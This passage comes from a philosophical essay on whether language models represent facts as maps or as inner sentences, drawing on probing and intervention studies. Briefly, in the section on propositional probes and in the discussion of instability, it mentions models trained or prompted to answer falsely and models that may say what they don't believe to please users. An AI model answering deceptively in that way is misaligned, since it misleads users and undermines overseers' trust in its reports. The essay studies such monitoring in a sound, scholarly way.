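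The model adds these tags instead of multiplying them as a tensor product would. If it also added the four activations together, the tags would have the same total under either pairing, and the pairing would be lost. The pairing survives because a transformer keeps a separate activation for each word, which also makes the parts easier to separate than those of a tensor product. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activation for one country with the activation for a different country from another text, the model linked the new country to the same person. This separation comes partly from the input, which is already a sequence of separate words.

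The tags aren't specific to countries either. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the tags with ones from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with the task's own tags, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruits, and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, but only 0.47 with tags from short biographies. Guessing would give 0.33. They also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method. So the model has a fairly general way of linking things to properties, but this falls short of what Evans required.

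Mixtures of tags often work as tags too, and the model confuses things whose tags are close together. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found a related weakness with longer lists, such as a list of twenty pairs that begins "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie". The nine models studied find an answer partly by its pair's place in the list. In a small Gemma model, this determined the answer near either end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where its choices spread to neighbouring pairs. Models compensate by also looking up the other item in the pair and by using a direct pointer to the answer. Together, the three methods predicted the models' output probabilities with 95% agreement.

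One would expect a slightly misplaced marker on a line to be mistaken for its neighbour. Words in a sentence have no such neighbours, since "Ann" is no closer in meaning to the next name than to any other. The method these models use to link a person to a property, as a sentence does, is therefore partly map-like.

### From tags to propositions

Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used the tags to read complete statements, such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), from a model's activations. They studied Tulu-2-13b, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. Each of their texts gives a country, an occupation and a favourite food for each of two people, so it contains six statements.

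Feng and colleagues' method first applies four linear probes, for names, countries, occupations and foods, to the activation at every word. Each probe outputs either a value, such as "Italy", or nothing. The method then uses a similarity measure to compare the tags and assigns each country, occupation and food to the name that matches it best. To find where the tags are, Feng and colleagues erased the difference between two tags, so that the model could only guess, then searched for small changes that restored correct answers. They found that 50 of the 5,120 dimensions were enough.

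The probes were trained on simple templates, then tested on short stories and Spanish translations written by GPT-3.5. Overlap in the table is the number of statements found in both the probe's list and the correct list, divided by the number found in either.

| Texts | Probes: all six correct | Probes: overlap | Asking the model: all six correct | Asking the model: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
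| Templates | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stories | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| Spanish | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.40 | 0.78 |

When Feng and colleagues compared activations on fifty random dimensions instead, the probes never got all six statements right, so the method depends on the dimensions that carry the tags.

The probes can be right even when the model answers wrongly, so they don't simply predict what it will say. When the researchers put "Always answer the opposite" before the templates, the model gave all six correct answers only 7% of the time, while the probes were right 98% of the time. They also trained a copy of the model to answer questions about Spanish texts wrongly. Its answers had no overlap with the correct statements, while the probes' output had an overlap of 0.68.

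However, the probes don't detect the "LivesIn" part of the statement. Countries occur with only one predicate in these texts, so the method infers the predicate from the fact that Italy is a country. If a text said that Greg had always avoided Italy and the model gave "Greg" and "Italy" matching tags, the output would still be LivesIn(Greg, Italy). The probes find only that Greg goes with Italy, which a map could also show with a pin labelled "Greg". The texts also don't describe relations between two people, such as Greg teaching Anna, where it matters who has which role. Feng and colleagues leave such roles to future work.

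### Who did what to whom

Two years later, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues tested roles directly in *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026). For example, the same concepts are involved when a model means to deceive its user and when a user means to deceive the model. They asked whether the part of a model's activations that other researchers call its workspace represents this difference.

The idea of the workspace comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) by Wes Gurnee, Nicholas Sofroniew and colleagues, who studied Anthropic's Claude models. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they looked for the change in an activation that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. They did this by averaging over a thousand texts how the last layer's activation h<sub>final</sub> responds to small changes in an earlier activation h<sub>ℓ</sub>:

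J<sub>ℓ</sub> = average of ∂h<sub>final</sub>/∂h<sub>ℓ</sub>.

Multiplying h<sub>ℓ</sub> by J<sub>ℓ</sub>, and then by the matrix that turns final activations into word scores, gives a list of words the model is ready to output. The workspace is the part of the activation that a few of these word directions, usually no more than 25, can account for. It typically makes up less than a tenth of the variation in activations.

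The workspace has a large effect for its size. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had "spider" in its workspace and answered 8. When the researchers swapped the code for "spider" with the code for "ant", it answered 6. Such swaps produced the expected answer in 70% of 50 similar questions.

Another experiment resembles a test of the generality constraint. The researchers replaced the code for France with the code for China in statements about a country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave China's instead. Across sixteen kinds of statement about countries, months, animals and numbers, the expected answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the change was twice as strong. Replacements worked best for countries and worst for number words. One code can therefore contribute to many different thoughts, though far from reliably.

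But a list of words the model is ready to output doesn't show who does what. To test whether the workspace contains this information in some other form, Dawlah and colleagues wrote 2,400 sentences in families of four. In one family, the doctor treats the lawyer in two sentences and the lawyer treats the doctor in the other two, and each person is mentioned first in one sentence of each pair. They trained linear probes to predict who did the treating from the activation at the end of the sentence. A score of 0.5 is chance.

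| Part of the activation | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 0.989 | 0.975 | 0.978 |
| All except the workspace | 0.984 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| A random part with as many dimensions | 0.643 | 0.589 | 0.590 |
| The workspace | 0.587 | 0.573 | 0.574 |

The models clearly register who did what, but almost none of this information is readable in the workspace. Non-linear probes didn't change the result.

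It is less clear that the models have a code for "agent" that is the same whoever fills the role. Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on some pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a pair they had left out. At the word for the person, probes using the complete activation had an accuracy of only 0.594 to 0.644. At the end of the sentence, accuracy was below chance, which they attribute to the design of the test. The probe there has to classify whether a specific member of the pair acted, and with a new pair it probably cannot identify which person that is. The test at the word for the person is fairer, and it suggests that the near-perfect scores depend heavily on familiar pairs.

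The interventions had mixed results. Pushing a person's activations along a direction for "agent" made two of the models more likely to name that person as the one who acted. But it had no more effect on how they distinguished the two roles than pushing along the direction for someone who wasn't in the sentence. The edits may just have been too weak, because a check on the editing method, exchanging "doctor" for "nurse", failed on all three models. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, removing the ten strongest workspace directions at the person's word cut accuracy about who acted from 0.990 to 0.740, while removing random directions did little role-specific damage. The other two models showed no role-specific damage. The workspace may therefore contribute to binding in some models, even though probes can hardly read roles from it.

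None of this is strong evidence against a language of thought. Fodor never claimed that Mentalese was a spoken language, so his theory doesn't require the grammar of Mentalese to be in the part of a model closest to speech.

McCoy and colleagues found better evidence that networks can represent roles and fillers separately. They fitted a tensor-product formula to the activations of several networks, then replaced the original activations with the formula's output. The networks' behaviour hardly changed. For the input "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they edited the activations to move "clever" from the role of subject's adjective to object's adjective. The model then behaved as if the sentence had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula also worked for combinations it hadn't been fitted to, such as "scientist" as the subject of a sentence when it had been fitted to the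 word only in other roles. This is hard to explain if a network has an unrelated code for each pair of word and role.

### New combinations and reversed facts

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument is about what thinkers can do, so researchers have also tested it by studying networks' behavior alone. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to carry out simple written commands. Networks that had learned "walk twice" and the single word "jump" almost always failed at "jump twice".

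In *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-Learning Neural Network* (2023), the same two researchers trained a small transformer on a long series of tiny invented languages that gave the same words different meanings, then compared it with people on a new language. For example, if "dax" means a red circle and "fep" means three times, "dax fep" means three red circles. People answered about four in five new instructions correctly. The network did about as well and made some of the same mistakes, but it failed other tests that needed longer answers than it had practised.

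Lake and Baroni showed that a standard network can learn to recombine words much as people do. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that the network does so only because its training rewarded recombination, so its design still doesn't explain why thought must be systematic. But people also get a lot of practice recombining words, and their systematicity may need the same kind of explanation.

Large language models can now do some recombination without special training of this kind. *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (Qin, Cohen and Reddy, 2026) tested eleven models on fourteen kinds of relation, including family ties and comparisons of age. Models above about ten billion parameters could usually work out relationships that the text didn't state, and could do so just as well when the names were random three-letter strings, which they could hardly have associated with families or ages before.

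The main evidence against systematicity in these models concerns facts they learn in training. In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues trained models on statements about invented people, such as one naming the composer of a piece of music. If the name always came first, the models couldn't produce it when given the description. They found a similar gap for real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name.

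This isn't quite a failure of systematicity in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense. They asked whether someone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, which is a different thought and may be false. Here the fact is the same both times and only the starting point differs. GPT-4 could easily process a sentence about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, but it lacked access to a fact it had stored under another name. Similarly, Meng and colleagues' edit about the Eiffel Tower affected the model only when the tower's name appeared.

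Neither the map view nor the language-of-thought view predicts that a fact about a mother and son can be retrieved from only one of their names. On a family tree, the same line connects mother to son and son to mother, and a thinker who had stored a sentence about the two could search for it by either name. An index with one entry per celebrity does predict the one-way retrieval.

Much of the failure seems to come from how models learn. Berglund and colleagues found that models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, and Qin and colleagues' models do this with random names, identifying a girl's mother from a statement about whose daughter she is. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, greatly reduced the failure by also training models on text with the word order reversed. So the old result doesn't show that networks can't use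 a fact in both directions. However, a model that now answers correctly about Mary Lee Pfeiffer may just have seen more text that mentions her first.

### Language-like structure beside map-like structure

Qin and colleagues' experiments on activations come closest to comparing the two formats in a single task. In one, the model read that Alice has a daughter, Beth, and that Beth has a daughter, Carol. The researchers replaced the activations at the first "Beth" with those for "Eve" from a text about a different family, in which Eve's mother was Daisy. The model then treated Alice as Eve's mother and Carol as her daughter. If it had stored "has mother Daisy" as a property of Eve, it should have kept treating Daisy as her mother.

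Qin and colleagues conclude that the model has an abstract structure with a stand-in for each of the three people, and that it attaches the names to the stand-ins. They describe the activation for a name n in a role s as approximately

a(n, s) ≈ φ<sub>name</sub>(n) + φ<sub>role</sub>(s).

If this is right, the difference between two roles should be the same whoever fills them. The researchers measured this difference with one name, then used it to make the model treat two other people as if they had swapped places. A format with role-filler independence should pass this test.

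The models mostly stored each stated relationship as a separate link between two people and combined the links only when a question required it. Despite the paper's title, this isn't much like a map. A map or a family tree would already show Alice's relation to Carol once the other two relationships were on it. Similarly, in Tang and colleagues' work on objects in boxes, probes found no consistent record of all the boxes' contents at the end of the text, even in Llama-3.1-70B. Language models seem to represent new facts from a prompt more as a short list of sentences than as a picture.

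Maps and sentences can have the same mathematical form. Lee and colleagues' probe for the Othello network used a tensor product, with squares as the roles and "mine", "yours" and "empty" as the fillers. McCoy and colleagues' formula for sentences is also a tensor product, with grammatical positions as the roles. A good fit to a tensor product therefore doesn't show whether a network's format is map-like or sentence-like. The two formats differ in their codes for the roles. Neighbouring squares have similar codes, so the codes partly reproduce the layout of the board. In a sentence, the codes for "subject" and "object" can be any distance apart, as long as the network can distinguish them.

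The two kinds of structure also occur in closely related networks. Gurnee and Tegmark read the latitudes and longitudes of places from Llama 2 models, including the 13-billion-weight version. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt read who lives where from Tulu-2-13b, a further-trained version of Llama 2. The activation for "Italy" in such a model probably carries both a rough position on the globe and a tag that links it to Greg. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect this kind of mixture in human minds, although the language-like part here has only some of the properties they attribute to a language of thought. The experiments give good evidence of separable parts, some evidence of independent roles, and much less evidence about predicates. They didn't test for a general "not" or "or".

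It is also unclear whether models use binding tags and map-like positions together. Researchers could tell a model that Greg lives in one town and Anna in another, shift the model's representation of Greg's town north, and ask who lives further north. If the answer changed, the model would be combining the tag that links Greg to his town with the town's position to reach a thought about Greg that neither could provide alone.

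## From a map to a belief that something is so

The propositional probes that Feng and colleagues built produce statements such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), which someone can believe. A map of an Othello board contains no statements. If the Othello network has such a map, anyone who credits the network with believing that e4 is black has to explain how a map can have the same content as a sentence.

### Maps that rule out worlds

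One explanation treats a proposition as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker applied this idea to belief in 1984, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a similar approach by Lewis. On this account, the content of a belief is the set of worlds in which the belief is true. Someone who believes that Collingwood is east of Fitzroy has ruled out the worlds in which it isn't. The definition doesn't depend on words, subjects or predicates, so a map can have this kind of content as easily as a sentence can.

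Suppose a board has four squares, and each can be mine, yours or empty. There are 3<sup>4</sup> = 81 possible worlds, and square one is mine in 3<sup>3</sup> = 27 of them, because the other three squares can be in any state. A map with a "mine" marker on square one and three blank cells, which leave the other squares' states open, fits the same 27 worlds as the sentence "square one is mine". The map and the sentence therefore have the same content.

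Any set of worlds counts as a proposition. Each of the 81 worlds can be in the set or out of it, which gives 2<sup>81</sup> propositions. A complete map, with a state for every square, fits only one world. A proposition is true according to the map if it includes that world, and the other 80 worlds can each be in or out. So 2<sup>80</sup> propositions, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup>, are true according to the map.

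Some of these are disjunctions, such as "square one or square two is mine", which no single map of this kind can have as its exact content. But if a map that shows square one as mine is accurate, this disjunction is true. A thinker with a single map can therefore believe the disjunction, though only by believing something more specific. To believe only the disjunction, she could use two maps, one marking square one as "mine" and the other marking square two. Each fits 27 worlds, and 9 fit both, so together they cover 27 + 27 − 9 = 45, exactly those in which the disjunction holds. She would also have to treat the two maps as alternatives, which would work like "or" even though neither map has a symbol for it.

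Stalnaker thought that possible worlds are also a good way to describe half-formed beliefs. A child may learn to say "Daddy is a doctor" long before she understands what doctors are. If believing this consists in having a certain inner sentence, it is hard to say when she starts to believe it. On Stalnaker's account, she can at first rule out only some of the possibilities in which her father isn't a doctor, and she rules out more as she learns.

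The account has a well-known problem. Mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so the account implies that the belief that 1 + 1 = 2 has the same content as the belief that the cosine of 0 is 1, and that anyone who has one has the other. Stalnaker replied that these are really beliefs about sentences, such as the belief that "1 + 1 = 2" expresses a truth, but few philosophers have accepted this reply.

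A similar problem affects the Othello network. The moves of a game determine the board, so if we consider only worlds in which the players follow the rules, a network that merely stored the moves would already have a state that excludes every world in which e4 isn't black. But researchers used weak probes and interventions to find out whether the network had worked out the board or only stored the moves.

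Stalnaker could answer that belief also depends on what a state does. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* quotes him defining belief as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's others were true. A network that stored the moves but couldn't use them to find legal replies wouldn't have the right dispositions. This is a good answer, but it means a set of worlds isn't enough to explain what makes a state the belief that e4 is black.

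### Too many beliefs

Someone who glances at four squares does not seem to acquire 10<sup>24</sup> beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general worry that the map view "overgenerates" beliefs, while the sentence view generates too few. Someone who knows that there are eight planets also believes that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on for every larger number, and she can't have a stored sentence for each of these beliefs. A mental map of the solar system would account for all of them, but it would also show that the number of planets is a perfect cube, which may never have occurred to her.

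Sentences also produce the excess. On the possible-worlds account, "square one is mine" guarantees every proposition that includes its 27 worlds, and there are 2<sup>54</sup> such propositions, or about 1.8 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Defenders of inner sentences can avoid the excess by counting only stored sentences as beliefs, but a map doesn't include a list of the facts its owner believes.

Most representationalists distinguish explicit from implicit belief. Someone explicitly believes that there are eight planets if she has a stored representation with that content. She implicitly believes that there are fewer than nine if she can quickly derive this from what she has stored, a criterion from Dennett. Speed is a matter of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between what she implicitly believes and what she could work out but doesn't yet believe.

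It is harder to say what is explicit on a map. If each marker is an explicit belief, the map begins to look like Pratt's list of pairs. If only the map as a whole is explicit, "square one is mine" is as implicit as "an odd number of squares are mine". The first is still easier to read off the map, because it requires looking at only one square rather than all four. A map theorist can therefore say that people believe what they can easily read off their maps.

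How easy this is depends on the reader. Suppose a network encodes each square separately, and a linear probe adds up one number for the state of each square. It can easily detect that at least two squares are mine, by counting 1 for each "mine" and 0 for anything else. But it can't detect that squares one and two match. Let m<sub>1</sub> and y<sub>1</sub> be its numbers for "mine" and "yours" on square one, and m<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>2</sub> those for square two, while the other squares stay empty. The probe would need

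m<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> above some threshold, and  
m<sub>1</sub> + y<sub>2</sub> and y<sub>1</sub> + m<sub>2</sub> below it.

This is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total. A person would see the match at a glance, so linear readability would be an odd test of what a system believes.

A better test is what the system itself extracts from the map. Later layers of the Othello network use the board to find legal moves, so they respond to lines of discs, but we have no reason to think they respond to whether the number of discs is odd. By this test, the network's map gives it relatively few beliefs, and a thinker who used the same map for more purposes would have more. The test seems to me to fit how we ordinarily attribute beliefs only if "use" includes what a thinker would do when asked, since people believe many things about a map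 that they have never needed to apply.

Chalmers meets a practical version of the same problem in his proposal for a "thought logging" system, which would list an AI system's propositional attitudes over time. A system that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so a complete log would be infinite. He suggests logging only active attitudes, or the most significant ones, or letting users search for attitudes that meet some criterion. Searching suits maps well, because people normally look up the fact they need on a map rather than list everything it shows.

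### Beliefs that act one at a time

In 1990 Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that if certain neural networks are good models of human memory, then eliminativism, the view that there are no beliefs, is true. (This is William Ramsey, not the Frank Ramsey who compared beliefs to maps.)

The argument starts from Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that ordinary, or folk, psychology treats beliefs as separate states that have meaning and individually help to cause behaviour. They called this propositional modularity. Suppose a man walks to a shop, believing that it sells coffee and that his friend works there. Either belief could have caused the trip, but we assume there is a fact about which one did. We also assume he could lose one belief and keep the other.

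In the networks that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had in mind, the same weights would store the information about both the coffee and the friend, and every weight would contribute to every answer. No part of such a network would be the belief about the coffee, so there would be no fact about whether that belief had caused anything. If human memory works this way, nothing in people's heads matches the ordinary idea of a belief. Stich later described the argument as being about "certain sorts" of network models, which leaves open whether other networks have separate beliefs.

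The Othello network's codes for squares seem to meet the three requirements fairly well. After Black opens at e3, White can play f3 because there is a black disc on e4, and f5 because there is one on e5. If researchers change the code for e4 to white, the network should stop predicting f3 but still predict f5. Changing the code for e5 instead should have the opposite effect. When researchers edited single squares, the network's predictions did closely fit the altered boards. The code for e4 therefore has a meaning, researchers can change it while largely leaving the other codes alone, and particular predictions depend on it.

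This only partly answers the eliminativist, because the 1990 argument was about memory and the codes for squares are temporary activations. The evidence about weights is less favorable to folk psychology. When Cohen and colleagues edited one fact about a person in a language model's weights, the edit often changed other facts about the same person that should have stayed the same. The editing methods may partly explain this, but we would expect roughly the same result if many facts shared the same weights.

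A map theorist may not want to count the codes as separate beliefs anyway. Lewis calls "beliefs" a bogus plural and holds that a thinker's whole system of belief causes an action. If he is right that folk psychology leaves open whether beliefs are separate causes, the eliminativist argument fails at its first step, whatever researchers find in networks. Separate codes give Lewis's view no special support, though, because one would also expect them in a scorekeeper's notebook.

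Lewis would still need to explain the man's walk to the shop. He could compare the man's map with slightly different ones. If the man would have stayed at home had his map not shown coffee at the shop, then the part of the map showing the coffee made a difference to what he did. Researchers make the same kind of comparison when they intervene on networks. This kind of comparison requires a map with parts that can vary separately, but none of those parts has to be a belief.

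The comparison fails if either reason alone would have been enough. Without the coffee on his map, the man would have gone to see his friend, and without the friend he would have gone for coffee, so neither part seems to have made a difference. Fodor could say that the man retrieved only one inner sentence, and a map theorist could say that he consulted only one part of his map. But the map theorist then needs a fact about which part he consulted, and this brings back some of the separateness that Lewis wanted to avoid.

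### Whose propositions a probe finds

Researchers had to decide to look for the state of e4 before they could find the code for it. Researchers in a well-known experiment that applied possible-worlds content to language models also had to choose in advance what to look for. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) studied BART and T5 on texts about a changing situation. One set, Alchemy, gives the contents of several beakers and then instructions to pour, mix or drain them. The other, TextWorld, comes from text-based games in which a player explores rooms and handles objects.

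They defined the information state at each point in a text as the set of all situations consistent with the text up to that point. A proposition is true in an information state if it holds in all of these situations, false if it holds in none, and unknown otherwise. In a game, for example, whether an old key fits a door may be unknown until the player tries it.

Li, Nye and Andreas turned each proposition into an English phrase, such as a description of how much of a certain colour a beaker has. They ran the phrase through the same language model and averaged the activations. A linear probe then used this average and the activations for the relevant object's name or description to predict whether the proposition was true. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the probe got every proposition right about a single beaker, object or pair of objects, or about the whole situation.

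| | Alchemy: one beaker | Alchemy: whole situation | TextWorld: one object or pair | TextWorld: whole situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 75.5 | 14.3 | 96.9 | 53.8 |
| Untrained network | 64.9 | 0.4 | 74.5 | 11.3 |
| Assuming nothing changed | 62.7 | 0.0 | 74.1 | 9.7 |

T5 clearly keeps track of some changes, though its full representation of the beakers usually contains an error. It also uses this information. Li, Nye and Andreas took two texts that started from the same situation but ended by emptying different beakers. They copied the activations for the second beaker's description from the second text into the first, so that together they described both beakers as empty, a situation neither text had mentioned. T5's next instruction made sense with both beakers empty 75% of the time, compared with 38% and 29% for the two texts' original activations.

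But the propositions came from the researchers and, for TextWorld, from the game's software, which has a fixed list of properties and relations. The researchers could have used other propositions, such as "the first two beakers hold the same colour", and the probe would have classified those instead. Since Li, Nye and Andreas gave the propositions to the probe as English phrases, its output would look like a set of sentences even if T5 represented the beakers as a picture.

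This isn't a reason to dismiss the result, because on the possible-worlds account, whether a state rules out every situation in which the chest is locked doesn't depend on who thought of the question. As Chalmers notes, Lewis proposed recording a person's beliefs with sentences of the interpreter's language, although Lewis thought that the beliefs might be map-like. A sentence can correctly describe what a map shows, but that doesn't mean the map has a subject and a predicate.

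Some lists of propositions fit a network better than others. Linear probes of the Othello network failed when researchers labelled the pieces "black" and "white" but succeeded with "mine" and "yours", which is some evidence about which distinctions the network itself draws. Other experiments give evidence about where networks keep information. In Alchemy, researchers could read a beaker's final contents well only from the words that described that beaker. In TextWorld, they could read facts about an object from the words for a different object, with accuracy only 1 to 3 percentage points lower than from the words for the object itself. So the separateness that Ramsey, Stich and Garon asked for may vary even within one model, from one kind of text to another.

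Chalmers regards the need to choose propositions in advance as a serious limit, because a thought log should include beliefs that nobody anticipated. Sparse autoencoders don't require this choice, but he points out that they mostly find single concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Propositional probes find propositions, but only of the few kinds researchers have prepared.

### When a representation counts as a belief

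Even if a network represents e4 as black, it may not believe that e4 is black. A person can represent the same thing without believing it, by imagining that e4 is black or supposing it for the sake of argument.

Chalmers sets a low bar for counting a map-like state as a generalized propositional attitude. He says that the state's content can be a set of possible worlds, or perhaps a spatial structure, and that the system can be seen as endorsing that structure. He chose this broad category partly so that researchers could study what AI systems represent without first deciding whether the systems have minds. He also thinks that there are several notions of belief, and that disputes about which one is real belief are at least partly verbal. His view explains why a map can be right or wrong about e4, but it is less helpful for distinguishing believing from supposing. Chalmers admits that probing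 doesn't obviously extend to attitudes that aren't belief-like.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) set a stricter condition, that a representation is a belief only if being false would make it defective. Carrying information isn't enough, since tracks in snow carry information about animals, but the snow doesn't know anything about them. Imagining doesn't meet the condition either, because someone who imagines being a head chef hasn't made a mistake if they aren't one. A language model's training on text rewards only good predictions of text, so Hofweber and colleagues argue that its internal states are defective only if they lead to bad predictions. On this view, even an accurate world model inside it doesn't consist of beliefs. Later training that rewards truthful answers could turn such states into beliefs.

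Representing the board accurately almost always helps the Othello network predict moves, since a wrong board leads to illegal moves. But a network trained on games between players who often misremember the board might predict best by representing the board as the players remember it. On this argument, nothing would be wrong with that representation, even where it differs from the real board.

However, the argument may prove too much. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, yet people's beliefs can be defective just because they are false. A part of a system can have the job of tracking the truth even if the system as a whole was shaped for something else. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) make a related point in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They argue that a model may predict the next word by tracking the truth, in reply to critics who say that it can't know anything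 because it only predicts the next word.

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four requirements for a belief-like representation, each of which a system can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the representation is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is consistent, works for logical combinations of sentences, and stays the same when someone rewords a sentence without changing its meaning.
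- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whatever the subject.
- Use: the model relies on it, in the way one would rely on a belief, to decide what to output.

They argue that researchers need all four because something other than belief can easily pass a single test. In an earlier study by Azaria and Mitchell, probes identified true statements with more than 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently detected something that correlated with truth in the original statements. Coherence alone is also too weak a test, because "most Westerners believe this" can be as consistent across a set of statements as "this is true".

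Herrmann and Levinstein report weak evidence against uniformity in language models. Marks and Tegmark found that the direction in a model's activations that separated true from false statements could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein add that better methods might reveal a more uniform pattern, since what counts as reading a representation in the same way depends on the methods available.

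The Othello network meets some of these requirements easily. Its representation of the board is accurate and affects its predictions, and Lee and colleagues' probe could read every square with the same three codes. The representation's coherence is harder to judge. A probe that chooses the highest of three scores will never label e4 both mine and yours, so that kind of consistency comes from the probe's design. Researchers can combine two readings into "e4 is mine and e5 is yours", but this doesn't show that the network represents the conjunction.

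A deeper mismatch is that Herrmann and Levinstein look for an internal mark by which a model tags sentences as true or false, and maps have no such tags. A mapmaker shows that e4 is black by putting a black marker there, without adding a second mark to say that this is so. A thinker who had only maps might therefore fail their test even if she used the maps exactly as people use beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein partly allow for this, since they accept that a model might track the truth piecemeal and so have beliefs in some sense. Their requirements are reasonable for a model that has to judge sentences on any subject, but they aren't neutral between maps and sentences.

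### Dispositions, stability and goals

For dispositionalists, whether a thinker believes that e4 is black depends on whether it would, for example, agree that e4 is black and be surprised to find a white disc there. The tags and the map don't matter in themselves. If two networks gave the same predictions for every possible game, a dispositionalist who considered only dispositions to predict would attribute the same beliefs to both, even if one used a map and the other a list.

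A classic objection to dispositionalism is that a belief doesn't fix behaviour by itself. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and believes that umbrellas help. So it seems impossible to define the belief by behaviour without mentioning other beliefs and desires. Many later dispositionalists accept this and no longer try to reduce belief to behaviour. They also count private reactions, such as feeling surprised without showing it, among the relevant dispositions. The objection has little force when dispositionalism is applied to the Othello network. The network's task never changes, so we can say exactly how its predictions should differ if e4 is black. But its dispositions are so limited that a dispositionalist may doubt whether they are enough for a belief.

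Dispositionalists and representationalists would also interpret some of the experiments differently. The opponents used in Balogh and Jelasity's experiments provoked illegal moves from every chess network tested, although most of the networks' moves in ordinary games were legal. A representationalist could say that a network might still represent the board accurately but fail to use that representation. A dispositionalist would say that a network that tries to move a captured piece is to that extent not disposed to act as though the piece is gone, so it at most partly believes that the piece is gone. On this view, the format of the board representation would at best help explain why the network fails in some positions but not others.

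Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein draw on both traditions in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. They argue that language models have robust representations of the world, and count the Othello network's board as a representation. But they think belief also requires the right dispositions to act, because beliefs and desires require each other. On this view, a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for those actions to succeed.

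They regard instability as potentially the most serious threat. Slightly rewording a question can change a model's answer, which makes it hard to find one set of beliefs behind all its answers. One reply is that each conversation produces a different agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. Both replies fit the behaviour almost too easily, and they would be more convincing if researchers could show that a representation stayed the same while the answers varied.

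The philosopher Grace Helton holds that a thinker can't believe something unless she can revise that belief in light of strong evidence. Once training ends, a model's weights normally don't change. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models learn from what is in the prompt, so their active beliefs can change even if the information in their weights can't. The Othello network's representation of the board changes in this way after every move. But by Helton's standard, the facts stored in a model's weights might still not be beliefs, which would exclude most of what people ordinarily say a language model knows.

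Programs that use language models to carry out long tasks give stronger evidence of action. A coding agent can divide a job into steps, write and test code, and change its plan when a test fails. We might naturally say that the agent believes the code has a fault and wants to fix it, but Goldstein and Levinstein see reasons for caution here too. Users set the agents' goals, the agents Goldstein and Levinstein describe start each session without memories of earlier ones, and training may have given them a patchwork of tendencies instead of a coherent set of desires. They conclude that the evidence that language models have beliefs and desires is suggestive but not decisive.

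The Manhattan taxi network has a much simpler version of this combination of belief and desire. Its code for the taxi's position works like a belief about where the taxi is, and its "goal compass" works like a desire to reach the destination, since changing either one changes the turns the network chooses. This comes closer to Stalnaker's definition than anything in the Othello network, although the destination comes from the input and the network does not use it after the ride ends.

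## Whether activations can reveal a format

Changing the taxi network's code for its position changes the turns it takes, whether we describe the code as a point on a map or as an inner sentence such as "the taxi is at intersection 212". Psychologists faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when they disagreed about whether people imagine a scene using something like a picture or a set of propositions. John Anderson argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* (1978) that experiments on behaviour alone could not settle the question.

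### The mimicry argument

Anderson starts from the premise that predicting what someone will do requires specifying both a representation and the processes that operate on it. A theorist can therefore make up for a different representation by choosing different processes.

Suppose a system encodes a stimulus S as an internal state E(S), changes that state in steps with a process T, and turns the final state into a response with a process D. Let f be a translation that gives each state a distinct counterpart in another format, and suppose a computer could carry out f and its inverse, f<sup>−1</sup>. A second system can then use

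E\*(S) = f(E(S)),  
T\*(J) = f(T(f<sup>−1</sup>(J))),  
D\*(J) = D(f<sup>−1</sup>(J)),

where J is any of its own states. At each step it translates its state back, does what the first system would do, and translates the result forward again. If the first system goes from state I to T(I), the second goes from f(I) to f(T(I)). The two therefore pass through matching states in the same order and give the same response.

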